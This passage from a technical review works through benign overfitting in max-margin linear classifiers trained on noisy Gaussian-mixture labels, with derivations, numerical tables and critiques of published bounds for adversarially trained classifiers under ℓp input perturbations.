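w = αμ/‖μ‖² + v, with α = μᵀw.

The first part adds α to the score of a correctly labelled example and −α to the score of a mislabelled one. The noise along μ adds a term of size α/‖μ‖, which is negligible because ‖μ‖ is large. For every score to reach 1, v must add 1 − α for each correctly labelled example and 1 + α for each mislabelled one.

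Because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and have squared length d, the shortest v that contributes bᵢ to the i-th score is Σᵢ bᵢyᵢξᵢ/d, with squared length Σᵢ bᵢ²/d. The total squared length of w is therefore

‖w‖² = α²/‖μ‖² + (n/d)[(1 − η)(1 − α)² + η(1 + α)²]

= α²/‖μ‖² + (n/d)[1 − 2(1 − 2η)α + α²].

Increasing α makes the correct labels cheaper to fit and the wrong ones more expensive. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w that meets all the requirements, so α takes the value that minimises this expression. Setting the derivative to zero gives

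**μᵀŵ = (1 − 2η)ρ/(1 + ρ).**

Substituting this value yields ‖ŵ‖² = (n/d)(1 + 4η(1 − η)ρ)/(1 + ρ). Since m = 1/‖ŵ‖ and a = μᵀŵ/‖ŵ‖,

**m = √(d/n) · √((1 + ρ)/(1 + 4η(1 − η)ρ)),**

**a = m · (1 − 2η)ρ/(1 + ρ).**

The calculation treats every example as a support vector, which requires every example's coefficient in ŵ to be positive. Example i's coefficient is approximately bᵢ/d, and every bᵢ is larger than 2η because α is below 1 − 2η. The remaining overlaps between noise vectors change the bᵢ by at most about √(n log n/d), which is less than 2η if d is far enough above n log n. When the signal is strong, the noise vectors therefore have to be closer to orthogonal if fewer labels are wrong. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, the permitted deviation from orthogonality similarly has to shrink in proportion to η.

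With η = 0, the smallest bᵢ is 1/(1 + ρ), which tends to zero as the signal grows. The neglected noise along μ, at most about √log n/‖μ‖, can then exceed this bᵢ. The noise stays smaller if d is above roughly n‖μ‖√log n, which is the second condition that Wang and Thrampoulidis impose for correct labels.

The table applies the formulas to n = 100, d = 10,000 and η = 0.1. For comparison, the fifth column gives the centre distance with correct labels. The sixth gives the mislabelled examples' share of the total coefficient weight in ŵ.

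| ρ | ‖μ‖ | m | a | a with correct labels | Weight on mislabelled examples | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 10.3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 11% | 0.281 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 13% | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 11.3 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 16% | 0.101 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.1 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 21% | 0.100 |
| 4 | 20 | 14.3 | 9.2 | 17.9 | 34% | 0.100 |
| 25 | 50 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 49.0 | 46% | 0.100 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 99.5 | 49% | 0.100 |

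### Weak signals

When ρ is small, the formulas simplify to

m ≈ √(d/n) and a ≈ (1 − 2η)‖μ‖²√(n/d).

The wrong labels only reduce the centre distance by the factor 1 − 2η. At the threshold of Hashimoto and colleagues, ‖μ‖ = (d/n)^(1/4), the second formula gives a ≈ 1 − 2η. This case is the first row of the table, where the clean error is still almost three times the noise level. Doubling ‖μ‖ from there would roughly quadruple a, so the error quickly becomes near-optimal as ‖μ‖ grows.

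The training margin, by contrast, barely depends on the signal. When the labels are purely random (η = 1/2), m = √(d/n) and a = 0 for every ρ. The training examples therefore lie almost as far from the boundary when the classifier has learned nothing as when it has a weak but useful signal.

Classical margin theory cannot explain benign overfitting. Wang and Thrampoulidis examine a standard bound on the test error for correct labels. Its main term is 4R‖ŵ‖/√n, where R is an upper limit on the length of the inputs. With R ≈ √d and ‖ŵ‖ ≈ √(n/d), this term is about 4 for any n and d. An error probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative even when the actual error is tiny.

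### Strong signals

When ρ is large and η stays fixed, the formulas tend to

m ≈ √(d/n)/(2√(η(1 − η))) and a ≈ (1 − 2η)m.

For the example in the table, the limits are 16.7 and 13.3. With correct labels, a would keep growing along with ‖μ‖.

The weights in the sixth column show how the cap arises. The vector ŵ/‖ŵ‖² is a weighted average of the signed examples yᵢxᵢ. In this average, the correctly labelled examples contribute μ and the mislabelled ones −μ. For exactly orthogonal noise, Hashimoto and colleagues derive the total weight of the mislabelled examples as

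(η + 2η(1 − η)ρ)/(1 + 4η(1 − η)ρ),

and computing m and a from it gives the formulas above. The weight rises from η for weak signals towards 1/2 for strong ones. A mislabelled example far inside the opposite cluster needs a large correction, whereas a correctly labelled one already gets most of its score from μ and needs little. As the two groups approach equal weight, the μ contributions nearly cancel, and what remains is just enough to keep μᵀŵ near 1 − 2η.

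The ratio a/‖μ‖ is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and μ. By direct calculation, its largest value over all ρ is

(1 − 2η)/(1 + 2√(η(1 − η))),

which it reaches at ρ = 1/(2√(η(1 − η))). With 10% wrong labels the maximum is exactly 0.5, so the angle between ŵ and the true direction never falls below 60 degrees. With 1% wrong labels, the smallest angle is about 35 degrees. In this sense, a classifier that fits wrong labels never finds the true direction, although its clean error can be practically optimal.

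More training data also helps only up to a point. For fixed μ and d, ρ is proportional to n. At first a grows like √n, because the examples reveal the direction of μ. Beyond the value of ρ that maximises the cosine, which is about 1.7 when η = 0.1, a falls and eventually behaves like 1/√n, because the classifier has to fit each additional wrong label in the same d dimensions. This barely harms the clean error as long as a stays well above 3, but a smaller centre distance leaves less room for an attacker's perturbation.

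### Agreement with the published bounds

Inverting the square of the formula for a gives

1/a² = [4η(1 − η)n/d + (1 + 4η(1 − η))/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)]/(1 − 2η)².

These are the three terms that Hashimoto and colleagues obtain, with coefficients at most four times theirs. At η = 0, the formula becomes a² = n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d), which is the exponent of Cao and colleagues without its unknown constant. The middle term never dominates, because 1/‖μ‖² is at most half the sum of n/d and d/(n‖μ‖⁴) by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The upper bound for noisy labels can therefore omit it.

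The table compares the theorems for noise with variance 1 in every direction. It omits constants, factors that depend only on η, and requirements that ‖μ‖ exceed a constant or √log n.

| Theorem | Labels | Required dimension | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and Long | Up to a share η wrong, placed as harmfully as possible | n‖μ‖² and n² log n | ‖μ‖⁴/d |
| Wang and Thrampoulidis (Gaussian noise) | Flipped at random | n‖μ‖², n‖μ‖√log n and n log n | n‖μ‖⁴/d |
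| Cao and colleagues | Correct | n‖μ‖√log n and n² | n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d) |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Flipped at random | n² | 1/(n/d + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)) |

For weak signals, the calculation gives a² ≈ (1 − 2η)²n‖μ‖⁴/d, which confirms that the exponent in the earliest theorem is too small by a factor of n. If n is fixed, this changes only a constant, and both versions require ‖μ‖ to grow faster than d^(1/4). If n grows with d, the sharper exponent lowers the required signal length from d^(1/4) to (d/n)^(1/4), a tenfold reduction with 10,000 examples.

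No theorem in the table covers noisy labels with a strong signal when d lies between n log n and n². The calculation predicts the same m and a there, and simulations by Hashimoto and colleagues support it. They trained classifiers by gradient descent on Gaussian data with d = n^1.2, stopped once the direction had stabilised, and averaged ten runs for each n. With ‖μ‖ = n^0.2, which makes ρ large, the test error fell towards the noise level. It fell more slowly than with correct labels, which is consistent with a² growing like d/n = n^0.2 for noisy labels and like ‖μ‖² = n^0.4 for correct ones. With ‖μ‖ = n^0.05, exactly at the threshold (d/n)^(1/4), overfitting was not benign.

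## What has been proved about adversarial training on noisy mixtures?

Chatterji and Long's theorem covers training without an adversary. Chen and colleagues extended it to adversarial training in 2021 (revised in 2023). They keep the data model, the restriction to weak signals and most of the proof, but run gradient descent on the adversarial loss. Their two theorems bound the clean and robust error for a range of attack norms, both in the limit and after a finite number of training steps.

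Taheri and colleagues, and separately Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, had already analysed adversarially trained linear models when n and d grow in proportion. Chen and colleagues explain that those results are not directly comparable with theirs. Their argument requires d to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor so that the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, which is not the case when d is proportional to n.

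### The assumptions

Both theorems hold with probability at least 1 − δ under the conditions of Chatterji and Long, including d ≥ C·max{n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)}, ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) and a share of wrong labels below 1/C, for a sufficiently large constant C. They add the following:

- ‖μ‖² ≥ Cε‖μ‖q.
- ε is at most a constant R and at most the ℓp margin of the training data.
- Gradient descent starts at zero and uses sufficiently small steps.

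The requirement ‖μ‖² ≥ Cε‖μ‖q prevents the attacker from cancelling the signal. Hölder's inequality gives ‖μ‖² ≤ ‖μ‖p‖μ‖q, so the requirement implies ε ≤ ‖μ‖p/C. An attacker with ε = ‖μ‖p could move both cluster centres to the origin.

For p ≤ 2, the condition that ε stays below the ℓp margin holds automatically, because the ℓp margin is at least as large as the ℓ2 margin m, which is about √(d/n) for weak signals. With n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, m is about 100, so the constant R limits ε instead.

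The theorems require very small steps. After a first step of size 1/(Gdn), where G is a constant, later steps may be at most 1/(GdnM). For p = 2, M is roughly 2d + εd²/(m − ε), which limits steps to about 10⁻¹⁸ in the same example with ε = 1. For general p, the power of d in the second term is (p + 2)/2, which diverges as p grows, so the theorems exclude ℓ∞ attacks. They formally include p = 1, but M is infinite there too because it contains the factor q − 1.

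### The bounds

In the limit of infinitely many steps, the clean bound of Chen and colleagues is

**clean error ≤ η + exp(−C₁B²), with B = (‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖q)/((C₂ + ε)√d).**

The robust bounds are

**robust error ≤ η + exp(−C₁(B − ε)²) for p ≤ 2,**

**robust error ≤ η + exp(−C₁(B − εd^(1/2 − 1/p))²) for p > 2.**

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. Up to a constant factor, B is a lower bound on the centre distance a. The subtracted term is an upper bound on ε‖w‖q/‖w‖, which is how far the attack can move a point towards the boundary. For p ≤ 2, q is at least 2, so ‖w‖q is at most ‖w‖ and the distance is at most ε. For p > 2, the distance can be as large as εd^(1/2 − 1/p), when all the weights have the same absolute value. At ε = 0, the clean bound becomes that of Chatterji and Long.

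If n is fixed and ‖μ‖ = d^r, then B grows like d^(2r − 1/2), provided the attack leaves most of the signal intact. For p ≤ 2 and constant ε, both errors are therefore near-optimal for r in (1/4, 1/2], the same range as without an attack. The table shows how B and the attack terms grow when ε and all constants are set to 1.

| | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁶ | d = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for r = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
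| B for r = 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| B for r = 0.4 | 16 | 63 | 251 |
| Attack term for p = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack term for p = 4 | 10 | 32 | 100 |

For p > 2, Chen and colleagues require ε to be at most of order ‖μ‖/d^(1/q). Direct calculation shows that their bound allows a larger ε, because B exceeds the attack term when ε is below a small constant times ‖μ‖²/d^(1/q). This limit is larger by a factor of ‖μ‖. For p = 4, d = 10⁶ and r = 0.4, the two limits are about 0.008 and 2. Under the larger limit, a constant ε is acceptable whenever r is above 1/2 − 1/(2p), which is 3/8 for p = 4.

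The robust bounds need one more condition, which the theorems do not state: the bracket must be positive before it is squared. For r = 0.3, p = 4 and d = 10⁶, the table gives a bracket of 4 − 32 = −28. Its square is large, so the formula puts the robust error very close to η, although the attack can move a test point much further than the guaranteed centre distance. The formula comes from bounding the probability that random noise uses up the distance left after the attack. If no distance is left, the argument gives no bound at all. For p = 2, the bracket is positive when

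‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖ > ε(C₂ + ε)√d.

### The proof

Let zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ be the signed examples, ℓᵢ the attacked loss on example i, and L the sum of these losses. A gradient step of size α changes the weights to

w + α Σᵢ ℓᵢzᵢ − αεL·g,

where g is the gradient of ‖w‖q and has ℓp norm 1. The last term is the direct effect of the attack. Without it, each step would add a loss-weighted sum of signed examples, as in ordinary training.

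The proof starts with properties of the data that Chatterji and Long showed hold with high probability. Every signed example zᵢ has squared length between d/c₀ and c₀d for a constant c₀ > 1. The inner product of two different signed examples is at most c₀(‖μ‖² + √(d log(n/δ))), which is small compared with d/n. The product μᵀzᵢ is within ‖μ‖²/2 of ‖μ‖² for a correctly labelled example and within ‖μ‖²/2 of −‖μ‖² for a mislabelled one. The share of mislabelled training examples is at most slightly above η.

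To prove convergence, Chen and colleagues shrink all the inputs to length at most 1 so that the theorem of Li and colleagues applies. It follows that L never increases after the first step and that the direction of w approaches the robust maximum-margin direction. After t steps, the cosine of the angle between these two directions differs from 1 by at most a constant times log n/log t.

As in Chatterji and Long's proof, the central lemma bounds the ratio between any two unattacked losses exp(−wᵀzᵢ), which keeps the mislabelled examples from dominating training. Once the ratio passes a constant, the higher-loss example's effect on its own score outweighs all other influences, and the ratio falls. Below that constant, one step can increase the ratio only slightly, so it never exceeds 5c₀². The attack multiplies every loss by the same factor exp(ε‖w‖q), so the attacked losses have the same ratios.

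This controls how μᵀw grows. In a step of size α, a correctly labelled example adds at least αℓᵢ‖μ‖²/2 to it, and a mislabelled one subtracts at most 3αℓᵢ‖μ‖²/2. If the mislabelled examples account for at most one eighth of the total loss, the net gain is at least

(7/8 · 1/2 − 1/8 · 3/2) αL‖μ‖² = αL‖μ‖²/4.

The attack term takes away at most αεL‖μ‖q. Let S be the sum of step size times loss over all steps so far. Then

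μᵀw ≥ (‖μ‖²/4 − ε‖μ‖q)S and ‖w‖ ≤ (√c₀ + ε)√d·S.

The second inequality comes from adding up the lengths of all the updates. Dividing the first inequality by the second gives B, up to constants. The last step, concentration, is to substitute this lower bound on a into the sub-Gaussian error bounds given earlier.

The mislabelled examples' share of the loss is at most 5c₀² times their share of the data, where c₀ is larger than 1. As written, the proof needs this bound to be at most one-eighth, so it only covers noise rates below 1/40, or 2.5%.

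### Under ℓ2 attacks, ε does not belong in the clean bound

For p = 2, the limiting direction is that of ŵ for every ε below m, so its clean error does not depend on ε. The decrease of B in the clean bound as ε grows, which suggests that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, is therefore an artefact of the proof. Chatterji and Long's clean bound, which is the case ε = 0, holds for every ε below m.

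The same reasoning simplifies the robust theorem. Chatterji and Long's argument gives a ≥ ‖μ‖²/(c′√d) for ŵ, and the concentration step then yields

robust error ≤ η + exp(−c(‖μ‖²/(c′√d) − ε)²)

whenever the bracket is positive. No separate upper limit R on ε is necessary. In the limit, the ℓ2 theorem thus follows from two older results, the convergence theorem of Li and colleagues and the clean analysis of Chatterji and Long. What adversarial training adds for p = 2 is a statement about the steps before convergence.

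Part of the dependence on ε is an artefact of the proof for other norms too. The factor C₂ + ε in the denominator of B comes from bounding the Euclidean length of g by √d. Since g has ℓp norm 1, its Euclidean length is at most 1 for p ≤ 2 and at most d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p > 2. With this sharper bound, the denominator is C₂√d plus a term smaller than ε√d by a power of d. The term 4ε‖μ‖q in the numerator is different because the limiting direction does change with ε when p ≠ 2, although the bound may not reflect the size of that change accurately.

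### A missing factor in the loss-ratio lemma

The loss-ratio lemma has a more serious problem, which appears in both the 2021 and the 2023 proofs. For a large ratio to fall, an example's effect on its own score, which is of order d, must outweigh all other influences on that score. The attack's influence is of order nε times the overlap between g and the example. The factor n appears because the attack term is proportional to the total loss of all n examples.

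By Hölder's inequality, this overlap is at most ‖zᵢ‖q. Chen and colleagues bound ‖zᵢ‖q by the ℓ1 norm and then by √c₀·d, but when they collect the terms, they write the attack's contribution as 2nε√c₀, omitting the factor d. Restoring d gives a condition of the form d ≥ C·nεd, which requires ε to be at most of order 1/n. The theorems allow a constant ε, which this argument does not support once n is large.

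A sharper bound on ‖zᵢ‖q solves most of the problem. When p ≤ 2, q is at least 2, so ‖zᵢ‖q is at most the Euclidean length √(c₀d). The condition becomes d ≥ C·nε√d, or d ≥ C²n²ε². For constant ε, this follows from the existing assumption d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ). In the example with n = 100, d = 10⁶ and ε = 1, the sharper bound reduces the estimate of the attack's influence from order 10⁸, a hundred times d, to order 10⁵.

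For p > 2, the best general bound on ‖zᵢ‖q is √c₀·d^(1/q), which gives the condition ε ≤ c·d^(1/p)/n.

| Attack norm | Bound on ‖zᵢ‖q | Largest ε the lemma allows, up to constants | Value for n = 100, d = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any p, original bound | √c₀·d | 1/n | 0.01 |
| p ≤ 2 | √(c₀d) | √d/n | 10 |
| p = 4 | √c₀·d^(3/4) | d^(1/4)/n | 0.32 |
| p = 10 | √c₀·d^(9/10) | d^(1/10)/n | 0.04 |

The asymptotic statements for p > 2 still hold if n is fixed and d tends to infinity, because d^(1/p)/n eventually exceeds any constant. If n grows with d, a constant ε requires d to be at least of order n^p. For p = 4 and 100 training examples, this means about 10⁸ dimensions, compared with roughly 10⁵ under the theorem's conditions.

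For p = 2, the loss ratio needs no condition on ε. Here g = w/‖w‖, so the attack term only shortens w slightly. This shrinks all training scores by the same proportion, which brings them closer together and reduces the ratios between the losses. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) prove a result consistent with this for ℓ2 attacks on nearly the same data. Their theorem assumes d ≥ Cn²(log(n/δ) + ε²), which matches the repaired condition, and they remark that a finer argument removes the ε² term.

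Other flaws in the lemma are easier to fix. At one point the proof treats the example in the denominator of the ratio as the one with the highest loss. The induction hypothesis guarantees that its loss is within a factor 5c₀² of the highest, which is enough once the constants are adjusted. The 2021 version also tracked only the pair with the highest and lowest loss, although that pair can change from one step to the next. The 2023 version treats all pairs.

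R is described in the theorems as a "large enough" constant, but the proof works only if ε is at most 1/(2c₀^(3/2)), which is below 1/2. With the sharper bound on ‖zᵢ‖q, ε can be as large as order √d for p ≤ 2 and order d^(1/p) for p > 2.

### How many training steps do the bounds need?

For a finite number of steps t, the theorems replace B by

B − C₃‖μ‖ log n/log t.

This term shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring constants, B exceeds it only when log t is above √d·log n/‖μ‖, which means

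t > n^(√d/‖μ‖).

With n = 100, d = 10⁶ and ‖μ‖ = 50, that is 10⁴⁰ steps. A stronger signal cannot reduce this to a practical number, because the theorem requires √d/‖μ‖ ≥ √n. Even at that limit, 100 examples would need 10²⁰ steps.

The derivation of this term also contains an error. Chen and colleagues know that the cosine between the current and the limiting direction is within c₃ log n/log t of 1, and they use the same quantity as a bound on the distance between the two unit vectors. But unit vectors whose cosine is 1 − x are √(2x) apart. A cosine of 0.98, for instance, corresponds to a distance of 0.2, ten times the gap of 0.02. The 2021 version has the same step. With the square root in place, the requirement becomes roughly

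t > n^(d/‖μ‖²),

or 10⁸⁰⁰ steps in the example. The limit as t tends to infinity is unaffected.

The constant c₃ is not absolute either. Li and colleagues treat the margin as fixed in their proof, but it is only about 1/√n after the inputs are scaled down to length 1. Accounting for this would further increase the number of steps.

Fortunately, the whole term is unnecessary. The lower bound on μᵀw and the upper bound on ‖w‖ both hold after every step, with the same S, so dividing one by the other gives

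μᵀw/‖w‖ ≥ (‖μ‖²/4 − ε‖μ‖q)/((√c₀ + ε)√d)

at every t ≥ 1. Chen and colleagues divide only in the limit and then return to finite t through the rate of convergence, which is where the logarithm enters. Without this detour, and with the loss-ratio lemma repaired, their bounds apply from the first step onwards.

### Do the trained classifiers fit the wrong labels robustly?

Chen and colleagues bound errors only on test points and never show that the robust training error is small. Robust benign overfitting also requires a robust fit to the training labels, so Wang and colleagues call the claim of benign overfitting "questionable".

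The paper does omit the statement, as the criticism says, but the statement is true. When ε is below the ℓp margin, the robust maximum-margin classifier fits every label robustly by definition. Li and colleagues also prove that the attacked training loss tends to zero, at a rate of about log²t/t for a fixed step size and margin. Once the sum of the losses is below 1, every attacked training score is positive. For p ≤ 2, the assumptions of Chen and colleagues guarantee a margin well above any constant ε, so the condition on ε holds without further assumptions.

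A direct calculation shows that the robust fit arrives much earlier. At w = 0 the attack has no effect, so the first step makes w proportional to the plain sum Σᵢ zᵢ. Under the theorem's conditions on d, each example's product with itself outweighs its products with all the others combined. Every signed example therefore has a product of at least d/(2c₀) with the sum, whose length is at most √(2c₀nd). Dividing shows that every training point lies at least

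√(d/n)/(2√2·c₀^(3/2))

from the boundary, on the side of its observed label. For p ≤ 2, this is a robust fit for every ε below that distance.

With standard Gaussian noise, n = 100, d = 10⁶, ‖μ‖ = 50 and one wrong label, the mislabelled point is about 68 units from the boundary after one training step, on the side that matches its wrong label. The class centres are about 22 units from the boundary. For ℓ2 attacks with ε up to about 18, the classifier fits all 100 labels robustly and has a robust error close to η. Within the theorem's range, robust benign overfitting under ℓ2 attacks therefore does not depend on long training or on the special properties of the maximum-margin solution.

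Wang and colleagues prove the robust fit and the test bound together. Their theorem concerns two-layer neural networks trained with the logistic loss under ℓ2 attacks. Each hidden unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the identity function meets their conditions, so linear classifiers are a special case. Compared with the data model of Chen and colleagues, they additionally assume that the noise is strongly log-concave, which Gaussian noise is. For smooth functions such as the identity, they also require ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cd. After a number of steps that is polynomial in the relevant quantities, the robust training error is zero, the attacked training loss is below any chosen target, and

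robust error ≤ η + 2exp(−c(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ε)²).

Chen and colleagues state that the bracket must not be negative. Because they bound ‖w‖ with the triangle inequality, their bound on the centre distance also contains a factor √n that B lacks. With constants set to 1, the example above gives 25 for their bound and 2.5 for B at ε = 0. The formula for a from the direct calculation for ŵ gives 21.8 with 1% wrong labels, so their theorem underestimates the tolerable perturbation by about a factor of ten here.

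## How strong must the signal be, and where does robustness fail while clean accuracy holds?

For ℓ2 attacks and standard Gaussian noise, the formulas for the robust error, m and a answer both questions by direct calculation. The assumptions are the ones behind m and a: d is far above n log n, a fixed share η of the training labels is wrong, and ‖μ‖ is large. Adversarial training with any ε below m converges to the direction of ŵ, so the outcome depends on how ε compares with three distances:

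- ŵ fits every training label robustly if ε is below the training margin m.
- The robust error of ŵ is close to η if ε is several units below the centre distance a, and close to 1 if ε is several units above it.
- The direction μ has robust error close to η if ε is several units below ‖μ‖. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier is robust.

Robust benign overfitting therefore needs a − ε to be large, whereas clean benign overfitting only needs a to be large. Because a = m(1 − 2η)ρ/(1 + ρ) is less than m at every signal strength, there are always perturbation sizes ε between a and m. If a is large and ε is well inside this range, ŵ robustly fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and has a clean error near η, but its robust test error is near 1.

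The gap is wide. Subtracting the two formulas gives

m − a = √(d/n) · (1 + 2ηρ)/√((1 + ρ)(1 + 4η(1 − η)ρ)),

which falls steadily from √(d/n) for very weak signals to √(d/n) · √(η/(1 − η)) for very strong ones. Both values are large when d is much larger than n and η is fixed. With correct labels the gap would close as the signal grows, so for strong signals it exists only because of the wrong labels.

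### 100 examples in a million dimensions

In this example, n = 100, d = 1,000,000, ten labels are wrong (η = 0.1) and ‖μ‖ = 40. Then ρ = 0.16, and the formulas give m ≈ 105 and a ≈ 11.6. In the table, ŵ stays fixed and the attack varies.

| ε | Robust training error of ŵ | Robust test error of ŵ | Robust test error of the direction μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
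| 10 | 0 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.704 | 0.100 |
| 15 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.550 |
| 60 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 110 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At ε = 5, overfitting is benign in the robust sense. At ε = 20, the classifier still fits all 100 training labels robustly, but an attacker can make it disagree with the label on practically every test point. A typical input here has length 1,000, so the perturbation is only 2% of that length. Adversarial training at ε = 20 does not help, because it converges to the same ŵ.

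The training examples are much farther from the boundary than the test points because ŵ contains their noise vectors. A cluster centre lies 11.6 units from the boundary, and a fresh point's noise moves it by about 1 unit either way. A correctly labelled training example gains 93 units from its own noise. A mislabelled one starts 11.6 units on the wrong side for its observed label and gains 116. Both end up 105 units from the boundary, so the robust training error jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ε passes m. Until then it stays at 0 and doesn't reveal the failure on test points, although attacking a held-out set would reveal it immediately.

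The switch between success and failure does not depend much on the noise being normally distributed. Hashimoto and colleagues use Markov's inequality to bound the clean error under heavy-tailed noise, and the same step works under attack. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction and a is above ε, the robust error is at most η + (1 − η)/(2(a − ε)²). With a = 11.6 and ε = 5, this bound is 0.111. At ε = 20, the matching calculation shows that fewer than 1% of the correctly labelled test points are still classified correctly under attack.

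### Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

For ε between 15 and 37 in this example, ŵ fails although the direction μ is robust. The best attack on ŵ moves a point perpendicular to the boundary of ŵ, which brings it only slightly closer to the other cluster, where the other label really is more likely. The cosine of the angle between ŵ and μ is 11.6/40 = 0.29, so an attack of length 20 covers only 5.8 of the 40 units between the cluster centre and the midpoint of the two clusters.

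The attacker can even succeed without moving along μ at all. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction but leaves the score under the true rule unchanged. They prove that when the true rule is linear, a consistent ℓ2 attack on a point x exists exactly when

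ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵᵀx|,

where ŵ⊥ is the part of ŵ perpendicular to the true weight vector. The condition holds for any distribution of the inputs.

In the Gaussian mixture, the log-odds of the true label are 2μᵀx, so a perturbation perpendicular to μ leaves the label probabilities unchanged. With μ as the true weight vector, a consistent attack can lower the normalised score by ε√(1 − a²/‖μ‖²). The square root is 0.957 here, so the attacker needs ε ≈ 12.1 to reach the boundary from a cluster centre, compared with 11.6 without the restriction. At ε = 20 the robust error is near 1 even under consistent attacks alone, so the failure comes from the direction of ŵ rather than from ambiguity in the attacked points' labels.

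The comparison with μ shows that a robust classifier exists, but not whether any method could learn one from the same 100 examples, which are too few to determine μ in a million dimensions. Vilucchio and colleagues divide a classifier's misalignment into an algorithmic gap, which a better training method could close, and a statistical gap, which remains even for the best possible method with the same data.

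*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* shows that in linear regression, too, the interpolating solution's adversarial risk can diverge even when the true model is robust. The conclusion is less severe for classification, because an attack that changes the score but not its sign doesn't change the prediction. In the example, a perturbation of 5 changes every score but flips almost no predictions.

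### The signal that a given perturbation requires

The condition can also be read in the other direction, to find the signal needed for a given ε. A safety distance of a − ε = 3 keeps the robust error within about 0.0012 of η when η = 0.1. Rearranging the formula for a gives

(1/ρ + 1)(1/ρ + 4η(1 − η)) = (1 − 2η)²d/(na²),

a quadratic equation in 1/ρ. Setting a = ε + 3 and solving it for n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and η = 0.1 gives the required signal length ‖μ‖ = √(ρd/n).

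| ε | ‖μ‖ required by ŵ | ‖μ‖ required by the direction μ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 33 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 60 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 108 | 53 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 250 | 103 | 2.4 |
| 130 | 2,745 | 133 | 21 |
| 131 | impossible | 134 | – |

Without an attack, ŵ already needs a signal several times longer than the ideal direction does, because it has to find μ among a million coordinates. This initial cost makes small perturbations comparatively cheap. While the signal is weak, the required length is approximately

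‖μ‖ ≈ (d/n)^(1/4) · √((ε + 3)/(1 − 2η)),

so it grows only like the square root of ε + 3. Going from no attack to ε = 5 takes 13 more units of signal, even though the cluster centres have to be almost three times as far from the boundary as before. Beyond ε = 50 the trend reverses and each further unit of protection becomes more expensive. Above about 130, no signal is enough.

Adding dimensions raises the required signal at one end of the table and lowers it at the other. If d rises to 4,000,000 and the added coordinates contain only noise, the required signal for ε = 5 increases from 33 to 45, because μ is harder to find. For ε = 130 it drops from 2,745 to 266. The classifier can use the extra coordinates to fit the ten wrong labels, so fitting them interferes less with the direction of μ.

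### The ceiling set by wrong labels

As the signal grows, a approaches the limit √(d/n) · (1 − 2η)/(2√(η(1 − η))), as the last row of the table reflects. In the example, a levels off at about 133 and m at about 167, so ŵ is not robust to perturbations larger than about 133, however far apart the clusters are. Adversarial training with ε = 150 on clusters with ‖μ‖ = 10,000 would still reach zero robust training error, because 150 is below 167, but the robust test error would be near 1. A classifier in the direction μ would leave almost 10,000 units between each cluster centre and the boundary.

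The ceiling depends strongly on the noise rate. The following values are for √(d/n) = 100.

| Share of wrong labels | Largest possible a | Limit of m for strong signals | Largest cosine between ŵ and μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 343 | 357 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 206 | 229 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 133 | 167 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 75 | 125 | 0.33 |

When η is small, the ceiling is close to ½√(d/(ηn)). Here ηn is the number of wrong labels, so adding mislabelled examples lowers the ceiling, while adding correctly labelled ones hardly changes it. When the signal is strong, removing three quarters of the wrong labels roughly doubles the perturbation that ŵ can withstand. When the signal is weak, this helps little, because a then depends on the noise rate only through the factor 1 − 2η, which rises from 0.8 to 0.95 when the share of wrong labels falls from 10% to 2.5%.

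Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, use a different method to find the ceiling. They study the shortest weight vector that gives each training example a score exactly equal to its label. This vector equals ŵ when every example is a support vector.

Tsigler and colleagues write this vector as a multiple of the solution for correct labels plus a noise component perpendicular to that solution. The noise component does not depend on μ, so as the signal grows and the first part shrinks, the noise component makes up most of the vector's length. Their lower bound on the centre distance then depends only on the noise covariance. For noise of equal strength in all directions, the bound is of order √(d/n), which agrees with the formula above.

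Their result does not by itself establish a ceiling, because they expect but do not prove a matching upper bound on the centre distance when labels are wrong. The two-sided estimate of Hashimoto and colleagues provides that bound when the noise is roughly equally strong in all directions.

### The angle between ŵ and μ

A second limit applies at every signal strength, because the cosine a/‖μ‖ is at most (1 − 2η)/(1 + 2√(η(1 − η))). With 10% wrong labels this bound is 0.5, so ŵ tolerates perturbations of at most half of ‖μ‖, while the direction μ tolerates almost all of ‖μ‖. This is why the ratio in the table of required signals never falls below 2.

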